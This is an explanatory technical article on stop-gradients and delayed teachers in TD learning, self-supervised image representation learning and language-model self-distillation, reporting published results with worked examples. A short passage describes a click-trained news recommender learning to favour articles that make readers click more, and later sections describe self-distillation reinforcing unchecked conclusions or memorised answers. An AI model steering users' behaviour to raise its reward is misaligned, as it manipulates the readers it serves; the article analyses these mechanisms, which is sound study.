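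The full gradient can also be very slow, as Baird acknowledges. If a single state always returns to itself with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. Starting from an estimate of 0 with a step size of 0.1, the semi-gradient moves the estimate to 0.1. The full gradient moves it only to 0.001, because raising the estimate raises the target almost as much, which multiplies the error by 1 − γ in the update. Baird therefore also proposed mixtures of the two updates, intended to combine the semi-gradient's speed with the full gradient's guaranteed convergence.

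### When the estimates run away from the target

The semi-gradient is not guaranteed to shrink the gap between the estimate and its target. *Dual RL* (2023) points out that each update still moves the target. If the target moves further than the estimate, the gap grows.

Treating the target as fixed can make learning diverge even with only two states. Suppose the first state leads to the second with no reward, and a single weight w sets their values to w and 2w. All true values are zero, so w should be zero. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is 0.9·2w − w = 0.8w. With a step size of 0.1 and the target held fixed, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so w grows from 10 to about 22,000 in a hundred updates. The squared error rises throughout, and a smaller step size only slows the divergence. Following the full gradient would multiply w by 0.936 at each step and take it to zero.

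In ordinary experience the agent also leaves the second state. If the episode ends there with no reward, the update for that last step lowers w by 0.4w, while the first step added only 0.08w, so w shrinks. w explodes only if the data contain the first step without the second. This can happen in off-policy learning, where the agent learns about one policy from data that another policy produced.

Three things together make the estimates unstable: bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, meaning a model that shares parameters between states. Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. Removing any one of them would stop the runaway growth here. With complete rewards as targets, w would go to zero. With a separate table entry for each state, raising the first value would not change the second. With data from the agent's own policy, the last step would keep w bounded.

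The weights can diverge even when there are enough of them to represent the true values exactly, as in Baird's best-known counterexample. It has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The data cover all the states evenly, while the policy being evaluated always moves to the same state. The weights diverge for every positive step size, even if each update averages over all possible transitions and so contains no noise.

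Semi-gradient TD converges when the data come from the agent's own policy, the model is linear in its weights, and the step sizes are suitable. But it may not find the best estimates the model can represent. The known bound on its mean squared error is 1/(1 − γ) times the lowest achievable, which is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Slowing the target

DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen, had all three ingredients. It learned action values Q(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, from the target

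r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. It used a neural network, and it trained on random samples from a store of past experience, much of which came from older policies. This technique is called experience replay.

DQN's developers worried that an update that raises the value of one state often raises the value of the next state too, and therefore the target. They computed targets with a target network, a copy of the value network that stayed fixed for a set number of updates and then took on the current weights. Between replacements, the target doesn't depend on the weights in training, so the semi-gradient is also the full gradient of an ordinary regression loss, and training becomes a sequence of such regressions. Many later systems use an EMA copy of the value network instead.

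In 2015 the developers published a test on five games with and without each of two techniques, the target network and experience replay. On Seaquest, removing the target network cut the score from about 2,894 to 823, a bigger loss than removing replay, which left 1,003. Removing the target network mattered much less on Breakout, where it cut the score from about 317 to 241, while removing replay left only 10.

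In the example with values w and 2w, the delay only postpones the instability. If the copy has weight w̄, the first state's target is 1.8w̄, so fitting it fully gives w = 1.8w̄. Replacing the copy then raises the target by the same factor, so the weight grows from 10 to 18 to 32.4. Replacing the copy earlier makes each increase smaller, but the weight still grows.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves a more general version for models that infer people's preferences from recorded choices. If each regression finishes before the target network, a frozen copy of the model, is updated, training is the same as approximate value iteration, which repeatedly computes all the targets and refits the model to them. The target network makes training more stable but doesn't change the solution it approaches, and training can still fail with off-policy data and a linear model.

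In other cases, refitting converges and the plain semi-gradient doesn't. Suppose two outputs, a and b, share the target 1.5(b − a), and b learns ten times as fast as a. The only fixed point is a = b = 0. Start at a = 0 and b = 1, where the target is 1.5. With plain semi-gradient updates, b rises towards the target faster than a does, which raises the target further, and both outputs go on to swing ever more widely. With the target frozen at 1.5, both outputs eventually reach 1.5. The next target is then zero, and both outputs go to zero and stay there.

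The trouble here arises because a and b learn at different speeds. If they learned equally fast, small plain updates would converge too. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) gives a similar explanation. It finds that target networks can reduce the effects of poor conditioning, which roughly means that an update acts much more strongly in some directions than in others. It also proves that training can converge with off-policy data and a nonlinear model, given a well-tuned delay and what the paper calls mild regularity conditions. Those conditions must exclude the w and 2w example, since no delay helps there.

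Other convergence results also need strong assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys several of them. For linear models, one result shows convergence when the main network learns on a faster timescale than the target network. For DQN, a 2023 result shows that the largest error in the learned values shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of stored experiences, so quadrupling N halves the error. But the DQN result assumes that the network can represent the true values exactly, which nobody can check for a game like Seaquest.

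### Gradient-TD methods

Another response is to keep the full gradient but choose a better loss. Gradient-TD methods do this by minimizing the projected Bellman error. For a given V, the targets r + γV(s′) may form a function that no setting of the weights can represent, so this loss replaces it with the nearest function the model can represent and measures how far V is from that.

Projected error handles the two look-alike starting states correctly. With B valued at 1 and C at 0, the starting states have targets of 1 and 0. The model must give both states the same value, and the closest it can get is 1/2. The correct estimates therefore have zero projected error, which can be determined from the learner's observations.

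The gradient of the projected error still contains a product of averages, but a second set of weights can learn part of it. In a linear model V(s) = w·x, where x is a list of features of state s and x′ is the list for s′, one such method uses these updates:

w ← w + α(δ·x − γ(v·x)·x′)

v ← v + β(δ − v·x)·x

The quantity v·x predicts the TD error in the current state, and β is its step size. The update differs from the full gradient of δ² only in using the predicted error, instead of the sampled one, to set how far the next state's value moves. In the A-split, the prediction for A at the true values is zero, so the values of B and C don't change. The w and 2w example has no randomness, so an accurate prediction equals the actual error of 0.8w. The update to w is then the step size times (0.8w − 1.8·0.8w) = −0.64w, the same as with the full gradient, and w shrinks to zero.

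This approach requires a second learner, which needs its own step size and has to stay accurate as w changes. Progress can also be very slow. On Baird's counterexample, the projected error falls quickly to almost zero, but after 1,000 updates the value estimates are still far from the true values. Once the projected error is that small, its gradient is small too.

*Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* found that simply adding a target network to Baird's mixture generally didn't help. The paper proposes a bidirectional target network, which uses a delayed copy of the network to compute the later value when training the earlier one, and the earlier value when training the later one.

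*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* goes further and recommends abandoning bootstrapping when inferring preferences from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. It recommends minimising the Bellman residual directly, with a correction for bias, which is the variance term in the formula above. One common correction trains a second model to predict the average target in each state. The squared error that this model can't remove is noise, and subtracting it from the loss leaves the squared residual. At A in the A-split, the true values have an average squared error of 1/4, all of it noise, so the corrected loss is zero. The correction doesn't solve the problem of look-alike states, so this method suits settings where the recorded data describe the state fully.

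### Doing without the delayed copy

A target network takes memory, and it slows learning because what the network learns about a reward doesn't affect the targets until the target network is updated. Several methods therefore drop it. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites DeepMellow, which replaces the maximum in DQN's target with a softer average over actions. The maximum tends to pick actions the network has overrated, so errors enter the target and spread. The paper also cites work from 2024 that drops experience replay and batch updates as well as the target network.

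Theory has begun to cover training without a separate copy of the network for computing targets. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) analyses two-layer neural networks that learn from targets computed with their current weights. It uses the mean-field approach, which treats a very wide network as a probability distribution over its units' parameters, and adds random noise to the updates. For each state of the network, the analysis considers the distribution that training would reach if the current target stayed frozen.

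This imagined end point moves as the network learns, so the proof has two parts. The first shows that, under a condition on the problem's constants, the network approaches the moving end point. The second shows that the end points get closer together. Combined, these results give exponential convergence for the final network, not just for an average over training. The paper describes this as the first such guarantee for mean-field semi-gradient TD. It makes target networks look less essential than DQN's results suggested, though very wide two-layer networks with added noise differ considerably from the deep networks used in practice.

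### Influence through actions

All of these methods concern how a learner's weights affect its own targets. The agent's actions also affect the targets by changing which state comes next, and a stop-gradient does not block this effect.

Suppose the agent in the A-split can choose between the fair coin toss and an action that leads to B nine times out of ten. TD learning gives the toss a value of 0.5 and the other action a value of 0.9, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action picks the second. The stop-gradient prevents training from moving B's estimate closer to A's, but it doesn't prevent the agent from choosing actions that make B more likely, and those actions get higher targets.

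The same holds when the agent learns a policy directly. A common update multiplies the TD error δ by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. This is a score-function gradient, and language-model training uses related updates. If the reward is zero, δ is positive whenever γV(s′) exceeds V(s), so the update reinforces an action just for leading to a state with a high enough estimated value. The estimate may be high because the state is good or because the value network overestimates it.

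In a news recommender that learns from clicks, the next state includes the reader. If some articles leave readers more likely to click on whatever comes next, V(s′) will include those extra clicks, and the recommender will learn to show more of those articles. Blocking the gradient through V(s′) doesn't change this. Setting γ to zero would remove V(s′) from the target, but the recommender would then get no credit for later clicks, including those of readers who came back because the articles were good.

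## What keeps a network that learns from its own outputs from giving every input the same output?

A temporal-difference target contains a reward, which comes from outside the network. But in some methods for learning from images without human labels, the entire target is a network's own output. These methods, a form of self-supervised learning, turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, that later programs can use for tasks such as recognising objects.

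Training starts by making two altered views of each image, for instance by cropping it at random, changing its colours and blurring it. Two crops of a photograph of a dog look different but show the same dog, so the loss rewards the network for giving them similar representations. This is meant to teach the network to ignore the cropping and colours and keep what the views have in common. But the network can also get a perfect score by collapsing, which means giving every image the same output, so that the representation contains no information about the image.

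Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also pushing the representations of different images apart. They often need to compare many images at once to work well. Around 2020, researchers found that they could leave out these comparisons if they blocked part of the gradient.

### SimSiam, BYOL and DINO

The simplest of these methods is SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. An encoder turns the two views into representations z₁ and z₂. A small second network, the predictor h, then tries to turn each view's representation into the other's, which gives the predictions p₁ = h(z₁) and p₂ = h(z₂). The loss is

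½·D(p₁, sg(z₂)) + ½·D(p₂, sg(z₁))

where D is minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so its lowest value is −1, when they point the same way. Each representation is a fixed target in one term and the basis of a prediction in the other, so the encoder still learns from both views.

BYOL, a slightly older method introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), gives the student a predictor and uses an EMA copy of the student as the teacher. The idea came from an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A simple classifier that used the outputs of a random, untrained network was right 1.4% of the time. Grill and colleagues then trained a second network to predict those outputs, and a classifier that used the second network's representation was right 18.8% of the time. If predicting a poor representation produces a better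 one, the better one can serve as the next target. BYOL's EMA copy replaces the target gradually, with m rising from 0.996 to 1 during training.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces DINO, which has an EMA teacher but no predictor. Both networks turn an image into probabilities over a long list of categories with no preset meaning, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Instead of a predictor, two adjustments to the teacher's output keep the networks from giving every image the same output. Centring subtracts a running average of the teacher's outputs, so that no category can dominate for every image. Centring alone would encourage equal probabilities for all categories, so sharpening exaggerates the remaining differences. With DINO's settings at the start of training, a gap of 0.1 between two categories'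 raw outputs becomes a probability ratio of about 12 to 1 in the teacher but only 2.7 to 1 in the student.

DINO depends on the teacher's weights lagging behind the student's. When Caron and colleagues copied the student's weights into the teacher at every step, training failed to converge. Freezing the teacher for a whole pass through the data worked surprisingly well.

### Training without the stop-gradient

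Chen and He trained SimSiam on ImageNet with and without the stop-gradient, changing nothing else. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its representations. The classifier's accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes.

The run without the stop-gradient quickly reached a loss of −1, the lowest possible, and its outputs stopped varying between images. Anyone choosing between the two runs by training loss would have picked this useless, collapsed model. The incentive to collapse was present in both runs, since both used the same loss, but only the run with the full gradient collapsed.

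The stop-gradient wasn't enough by itself, as Chen and He found when they changed other parts of SimSiam:

| Change to SimSiam | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No stop-gradient | 0.1% | Collapse |
| No predictor | 0.1% | Collapse |
| Predictor fixed at random values | 1.5% | Loss stays high, no collapse |
| No batch normalisation in the added layers | 34.6% | Poor training, no collapse |

(Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread across a batch of images.)

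Simple algebra explains the second row. Without a predictor, the loss is ½·D(z₁, sg(z₂)) + ½·D(z₂, sg(z₁)). The first term gives half of the gradient of D(z₁, z₂) that runs through z₁, and the second gives half of the gradient that runs through z₂. Each term supplies the gradient that the other blocks, so their sum is exactly half the full gradient, and the stop-gradients only halve the step size.

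The EMA copy turned out to be less important. BYOL at first reached only 0.3% accuracy without it, but later reached 66.9% when the predictor learned ten times as fast. An EMA teacher always comes with a blocked gradient, and Chen and He argue that this had made it hard to tell which of the two prevented collapse.

Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between two problems, much as some clustering methods do. One step fits the encoder to a stored target for each image, and the next recomputes the targets with the new encoder. Ideally, each target would be the image's average representation over all possible views. SimSiam uses just one view, and the predictor may make up for this. A version that kept a running average for each image supports this idea, since it reached 55.0% accuracy without a predictor. But Chen and He say their hypothesis doesn't explain why SimSiam avoids collapse.

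Grill and colleagues offer a partial explanation. If the predictor is always as good as possible, the student's loss measures the part of the teacher's output that can't be predicted from the student's representation. Removing information from that representation can't make this part smaller, so moving towards a constant output doesn't lower the student's loss. Making the teacher's output constant would lower the loss, but no gradient reaches the teacher.

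### A model with two weights

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, worked out the details for linear networks. The smallest example has one weight in the encoder and one in the predictor. Let each image be a single number x with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each view add its own random noise with variance 0.25. The encoder multiplies a view by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Half the average squared difference between the prediction p·w·x₁ and the target w·x₂ is

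½·w²·(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25)

The term in brackets is never below 0.45, because the noise in the other view is unpredictable. The loss can therefore reach zero only if w is zero, which makes every output the same.

The derivative of the loss in w depends on what the update includes:

- Full gradient: w·(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25)
- Stop-gradient but no predictor (p = 1): 0.25w
- Stop-gradient and predictor: w·p·(1.25p − 1)

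The first two derivatives always have the same sign as w, so gradient descent shrinks w to zero. With both a stop-gradient and a predictor, the derivative changes sign at p = 0.8, and w grows while p is between 0 and 0.8.

The predictor's best setting is p = 0.8. An unusually large x₁ is probably partly due to noise, so the best guess for the other view is somewhat closer to zero. If p is positive but below 0.8, the predictions are too small, and training makes them larger by raising both p and w. Raising w also makes the target larger, but the stop-gradient leaves this effect out of the update. When p reaches 0.8, w stops changing.

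Suppose w starts at 1 and p at 0.4, and both learn at the same rate in very small steps. Then p rises to 0.8 and w to about 1.22, while the loss goes up slightly, from 0.325 to 0.333. With the full gradient, w and the loss would both go to zero.

In this example w² − p² stays constant, so the encoder has to grow along with the predictor. Tian and colleagues prove a similar balance for linear networks of any size. This balance helps explain why developers want a predictor that learns quickly, but not too quickly. A faster predictor can avoid collapse from more starting points, but if it reaches its best setting almost at once, the encoder hardly grows. In experiments with BYOL on STL-10, a small image dataset, setting the predictor to the best linear one at every step gave about 40% accuracy, compared with 74–75% when gradient descent trained the predictor.

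Tian and colleagues used the theory to design a better rule, which sets the predictor directly but keeps it in proportion to the encoder's outputs. It reached 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a linear predictor trained in the usual way and 72.5% for BYOL's standard two-layer predictor. This is good evidence that the linear analysis captures something about real networks.

In the two-weight model, an EMA teacher doesn't prevent collapse without a predictor. The best student weight is then 0.8 times the teacher's, so the student moves towards this smaller value, the teacher follows, and both go to zero. Grill and colleagues likewise found that a similar method with an EMA teacher but no predictor collapsed once they removed its labelled examples. According to Tian and colleagues, the teacher's delay helps by giving the predictor an easier target at first, because the teacher's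 outputs are smaller than the student's while the weights are growing.

### Collapse is still a solution

If the network gives every input the same output and the predictor leaves that output unchanged, all the errors are zero. The update from the matching loss is then also zero, with or without a stop-gradient, so this collapse remains a solution. But the update doesn't push the network toward collapse, because the stop-gradient removes the part that would make the target easier to predict. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that BYOL has collapsed solutions and report that their runs never reached one.

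Whether training avoids collapse can depend on the starting weights. Suppose we add weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at each step, to the example, so that the two derivatives gain the terms 0.1w and 0.1p. If w and p both start at 0.1, they shrink to zero, but if they both start at 0.2, they grow to about 0.68. With a decay rate above 0.2, they always end at zero. Moderate weight decay is still useful because it makes the final representation depend less on its random starting values. On STL-10, BYOL was about 3 or 4 percentage points less accurate without it.

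In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), Ponce, Terver and colleagues extend the theory and remove several of its assumptions, such as that both views of an image follow the same distribution. They prove that for linear networks, minimising the whole loss always leads to collapse. They also prove a conjecture of Grill and colleagues that neither the stop-gradient procedure nor the EMA one minimises any smooth function, so both are among the updates described earlier that are not gradients of a loss. If either procedure converges, it can end at a collapsed minimum of the original loss only if the data has special properties.

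Results that assume training converges may not apply in practice. Ponce and colleagues trained a video model for 300,000 steps with a stop-gradient and again with an EMA, and neither run converged. In the stop-gradient run, the original loss was lowest early on, and accuracy rose and then fell. In the EMA run, accuracy levelled off.

For linear networks, they prove that the useful solutions are generally stable, meaning that training that starts close enough to one stays there. They don't prove that training reaches one from an arbitrary start, and in their linear simulations it didn't always. In 10,000 trials of a small model with weight decay and random starting values, training always converged, but 18% of the stop-gradient runs and 7.2% of the EMA runs ended with all weights at zero.

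### Samples that fit no class

In the two-weight model, unpredictable noise creates the pressure to collapse. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* that ambiguous examples can have the same effect. In their model, every sample and class label has its own adjustable representation, and the loss is the squared distance between samples and their labels. If every sample clearly belongs to one class, each class's samples and label gather at their own point. The loss reaches zero with the classes still apart, so merging them would not lower it further.

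Now suppose a fraction r of the samples fit no single class, and the loss pulls them towards all the labels at once. These samples settle at the average of the labels and pull every label towards it. The ordinary samples follow their labels inwards. However small r is, the samples and labels stop moving only when they have all reached the same point.

The classes merge slowly because they approach each other at a rate proportional to r. With r = 5%, they merge about twenty times more slowly than ordinary samples move to their labels, so a model can look successful for a long time before it fails. Yao and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained networks to match images with learned labels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then fell, even as the loss kept decreasing.

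They then added a linear predictor that predicts labels from samples and samples from labels, with a stop-gradient on the target. An example with two classes and r = 5% shows how this keeps the classes apart. Put the labels at 1 and −1, and let the predictor multiply its input by 0.975, the square root of 0.95. The first class's ordinary samples can stay at 1.026, where the predictor outputs 1, matching their label, and the ambiguous samples can stay at 0. For the label at 1, the predictor outputs 0.975. This equals the average of the samples paired with that label, 0.95 × 1.026 + 0.05 × 0, so the labels and samples all remain in place.

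Without the stop-gradient, training also adjusts the label as a target. The predictions aimed at it are 1 from the ordinary samples and 0 from the ambiguous ones, and they average 0.95, so the full gradient pulls the label down from 1. Yao and colleagues prove that if any samples are ambiguous, training with the full gradient can't come to rest at an arrangement that keeps the classes apart. Adding the predictor doesn't change this.

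When Yao and colleagues trained on MNIST with the stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high for all 200 passes through the data, and the distance between the closest labels levelled off above zero. The loss stayed well above that of the collapsing run, as expected, because some of the samples are ambiguous. They ran each setting only once, and they caution that rare collapses can still happen, especially in very long training.

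### Making collapse score badly

The alternative is to change the loss so that collapse no longer minimizes it. Contrastive methods do this by penalizing similar outputs for different images. When Chen and He added a predictor and a stop-gradient to one such method, SimCLR, neither helped.

Other methods put a penalty on the representations themselves. In the two-weight model, remove the predictor and the stop-gradient, which leaves a matching loss of 0.25w². The outputs have variance V = 1.25w², so this loss equals 0.2V. Adding a penalty for any variance other than 1, with weight c, gives a total of

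0.2V + c·(1 − V)²

With c = 1, the total is lowest at V = 0.9, where it is 0.19, compared with 1 at collapse. Training can now follow the full gradient, and a lower loss means a better model.

Stop-gradient methods and penalties may be more alike than they appear. In *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* (2022), Liu, Suganuma and Okatani argued that a predictor and a stop-gradient together make the numbers in a representation less correlated with each other, which some penalty methods aim for directly. They measured this effect in BYOL and SimSiam, then replaced the stop-gradient with an explicit penalty based on their analysis and got comparable results on ImageNet.

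In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) describe the usual safeguards against collapse, including stop-gradients and EMA teachers, as brittle and poorly understood, and replace them all with one penalty. The penalty projects the representations onto many random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a standard normal distribution, a test that identical outputs fail badly. Checking only the mean and variance would be weaker, because a value that is 1 half the time and −1 the other half has mean 0 and variance 1 but can only sort images into two groups. Balestriero and LeCun also prove, under certain assumptions, that a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions minimises the expected error on later tasks.

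In ablations, LeJEPA did not collapse without a predictor or a teacher. Adding back an averaged teacher slightly improved results for vision transformers, a common type of image network. The method also worked without modification on about 50 network designs, which all reached between 91.5% and 95% accuracy on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

LeJEPA's training loss, unlike SimSiam's, also indicates how accurate the model will later be. Across runs with different settings, lower losses went with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85%. The correlation rose to nearly 99% after a correction for the weight of the penalty. Developers can therefore use the loss to choose between models without labelled data.

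LeJEPA is about as accurate as the methods it is meant to replace. Balestriero and LeCun compared it with I-JEPA, which uses an EMA teacher, on eight datasets with all the labels available. LeJEPA averaged 79.5%, I-JEPA 78.5%, and an improved version of I-JEPA 80.7%. The LeJEPA model had about half as many parameters as the other two and trained for a third as many passes through the data.

An explicit penalty can fail to prevent collapse. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) tested seven self-supervised methods on data such as sensor readings, using the same encoder for each. LeJEPA, which uses such a penalty, often collapsed with its original way of making views, while DINO trained stably. They therefore gave LeJEPA different views, one with small fluctuations smoothed out and another with noise added to those fluctuations.

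With the new views, LeJEPA had the highest average accuracy on five of nine classification datasets when the encoder was frozen, but on only two after the whole network was trained further. In forecasting, its errors were up to about twice those of a frozen encoder with random weights.

The two-weight model suggests how collapse could happen despite a penalty. If c is below 0.1, the total loss is lowest at V = 0, because the penalty for collapse is smaller than the loss from mismatched views. Noisier views raise this threshold. If the noise variance is 1 instead of 0.25, c has to be above 0.25 to prevent collapse. A penalty weight that works for photographs could therefore be too small for time series if the two views have less in common, which would fit with Major and colleagues' decision to change the views. Developers can also use both kinds of protection at once. A version of JEPA in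 the same comparison had an EMA teacher behind a stop-gradient and penalties for low variance and correlated outputs.

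## Why are gradients blocked in the teacher when a language model teaches itself?

In the image methods, the teacher has no information that the student lacks. A language model can serve as its own better-informed teacher, because it often does better with more information in its prompt. For example, a model that has written a faulty program can often find the fault when the error message is added to its prompt. On-policy self-distillation uses the model with the extra information as the teacher and the model without it as the student. "On-policy" means the student learns from its own attempts, not from someone else's text.

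Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced a version called SDPO. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model reads a question x and writes an attempt y.
2. A program tests the attempt and returns feedback f, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, f includes that solution too.
3. The model reads the question again with f in the prompt, and computes how probable each token (a word or part of a word) of the old attempt now is. It doesn't write a new attempt.
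4. Training moves the model's probabilities without f towards its probabilities with f.

The third part takes little time, because a model can score existing text much faster than it can write new text. In one example, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, had to write a function that returns all numbers up to n. Its code included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model lowered the probabilities of the few tokens that caused the mistake and left most of the others almost unchanged.

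The loss adds up the disagreement at every token:

Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ sg(π(· | x, f, y_<t)) )

Here π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and y_<t is the attempt up to that point. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible tokens. It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

### What the full gradient would teach

Hübotter and colleagues block the gradient through the teacher because training would otherwise move the teacher's predictions towards the student's, regardless of the feedback. For example, suppose the student gives a faulty token a probability of 0.9, the teacher gives it 0.2, and only one other token is possible. The loss is then about 1.15. Without the block, training can reduce this loss by lowering the student's probability for the faulty token or by raising the teacher's.

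Networks compute such probabilities from log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of the loss is about 0.32 with respect to the student's log-odds and −0.70 with respect to the teacher's. The full gradient would therefore push the teacher towards the mistake more than twice as hard as it pushed the student away from it. Most of the training signal would teach the model to ignore error messages. This method would collapse if feedback stopped affecting the model's probabilities, because the loss would then be zero.

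SDPO also blocks gradients along a second path. The student's early tokens affect what it writes later, so it could lower its total loss by choosing openings after which feedback changes little, perhaps because they are too vague to correct. SDPO treats the sampled attempt as fixed, which keeps this incentive out of the update. Hübotter and colleagues tried an update that includes the effect of early tokens on later disagreement between student and teacher, but found no measurable gain to justify the extra complexity.

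### The same update as reinforcement learning

SDPO's update is also a score-function gradient, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy gradient. Each possible next token v gets its own score:

A_t(v) = log π(v | x, f, y_<t) − log π(v | x, y_<t)

This score serves as the advantage, which in ordinary reinforcement learning measures how much better an output did than expected. In the example above, the faulty token has an advantage of log(0.2/0.9), or about −1.5, and the alternative has an advantage of log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. The advantage is zero when both versions of the model give a token the same probability.

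GRPO, a standard method for training language models, gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, which depends on whether the attempt succeeded. SDPO can instead penalise only the faulty line of a failed program. But its formula contains no reward, so whether the program passed its tests affects training only through how the feedback changes the model's predictions.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO and GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. With the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. This fits the fact that SDPO relies on the model's ability to use feedback, which tends to be poor in small models.

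### A blocked teacher can still move

As the example with the single parameter w showed, an update to the student can also change a teacher behind a stop-gradient if the two share weights. Hübotter and colleagues compared four such teachers on LiveCodeBench v6:

| Teacher's weights | Best accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% | 44.4% |
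| EMA copy | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Trust-region mixture | 50.6% | 45.6% |

The EMA teacher moved 1% of the way toward the student at each step. The trust-region teacher mixed log-probabilities, weighting the initial model 99% and the current one 1%. Training eventually diverged when the current weights were the teacher. The order of the other three teachers is less certain, since each figure averages three runs and has a standard error of up to 0.9 points.

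A teacher that shares the student's current weights can keep strengthening a habit as the student learns it. As a simplified example, suppose the extra context always adds 1 to the log-odds of some habit, such as stating a conclusion without checking it. The student starts at log-odds of 0, a probability of 50%. A frozen teacher stays at log-odds of 1, or 73%, and the student stops there. A teacher with the current weights is always 1 ahead, so it is at 88% when the student reaches 73% and at 95% when the student reaches 88%, and both keep rising toward 100%.

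An EMA copy that closes 1% of the gap per step only slows this drift, to at most one unit of log-odds per hundred steps. The trust-region mixture stops it, because the teacher's log-odds are then 1 plus a hundredth of the student's, so the two meet at about 1.01. Useful corrections are less likely to cause this drift, because the error message no longer appears once the student stops making the mistake.

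*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training made the student more confident, and a teacher built from that student was more confident still. When the teacher was an EMA copy whose weights moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each step, responses became shorter and performance fell further than with a frozen teacher.

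Other studies favour a moving teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), where the teacher sees an expert's demonstration, a frozen teacher was stable but consistently gave worse results than an EMA copy of the student. Using the student's current weights as the teacher again made training diverge, which the paper attributes to the loop amplifying small random changes in token probabilities. *It Takes Two* (2026), which trains models to respect privacy, also found an EMA copy best overall. An update rate of 0.0001 left the teacher too far behind the student, while 0.01 could improve final scores but made training less stable, so the researchers chose 0.001.

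*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites another method, OPCD, which worked better with a frozen teacher on medical questions and the puzzle game Sokoban, and concludes that no schedule is best everywhere. The simple model suggests that one reason is that a moving teacher passes on the student's new skills but also compounds any habit that the context encourages.

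*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) argues that a frozen teacher limits how good the student can become, and attributes the limit to the frozen weights, not to the stop-gradient. The teacher's own accuracy doesn't fully determine this limit. One experiment used the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, where the untrained model succeeded in less than 3% of 64-attempt batches. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training. The initial teacher's token-by-token corrections were useful even though it could solve hardly any of these problems itself. But the teacher changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show how much a student could have improved with a frozen one.

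A compromise is to copy the student's weights into the teacher only at intervals, as DQN does with its target network. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) calls the time between copies an isolation period, because the student's fluctuations can't reach the teacher until the next copy.

Any change in the teacher also makes it harder for the student to match. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) proves a bound on the remaining disagreement between student and teacher under simplifying assumptions. If each update removes 10% of the disagreement and the teacher's change can add 0.01, the bound levels off at 0.1 rather than zero.

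The teacher's prompt can also make the teacher too similar to the student. Hübotter and colleagues added the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt, alongside the test results and any successful solution. With the attempt included, 30% of the teacher's own answers got the same test output as the failed attempt, up from 10% without it. The trained student's accuracy was also lower, at 44.5% instead of 48.3%. A stop-gradient can't prevent this, because the teacher is biased towards the student's answer before training begins.

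### What the student learns from the teacher

The loss rewards agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* illustrates this with a thought experiment about a question with two possible answers. If we swap which answer counts as correct and leave the model's probabilities unchanged, the loss, its gradient and the speed of training stay the same, but training that moved the model toward the correct answer now moves it toward the wrong one.

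The student's progress depends on how much the extra information helps the teacher. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with six kinds of teacher prompt. Before training, they measured how much more accurate the model was with each prompt than without it. The student later gained about 1.5 points for every point of this initial gap, and the gap explained 95% of the variation between prompts. The gain could exceed the gap because the EMA teacher improved during training. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the student gained only about 0.7 points per point.

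Giving the teacher the answer can also cause privileged information leakage, a problem discussed in *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026). If the teacher's prompt contains the answer 42, the teacher may give "42" a high probability before the reasoning has established it. The student can't see the answer, so it can match the teacher only by guessing confidently or by memorising the answer to each question. Li and colleagues report that SDPO's performance peaks early and then gradually declines.

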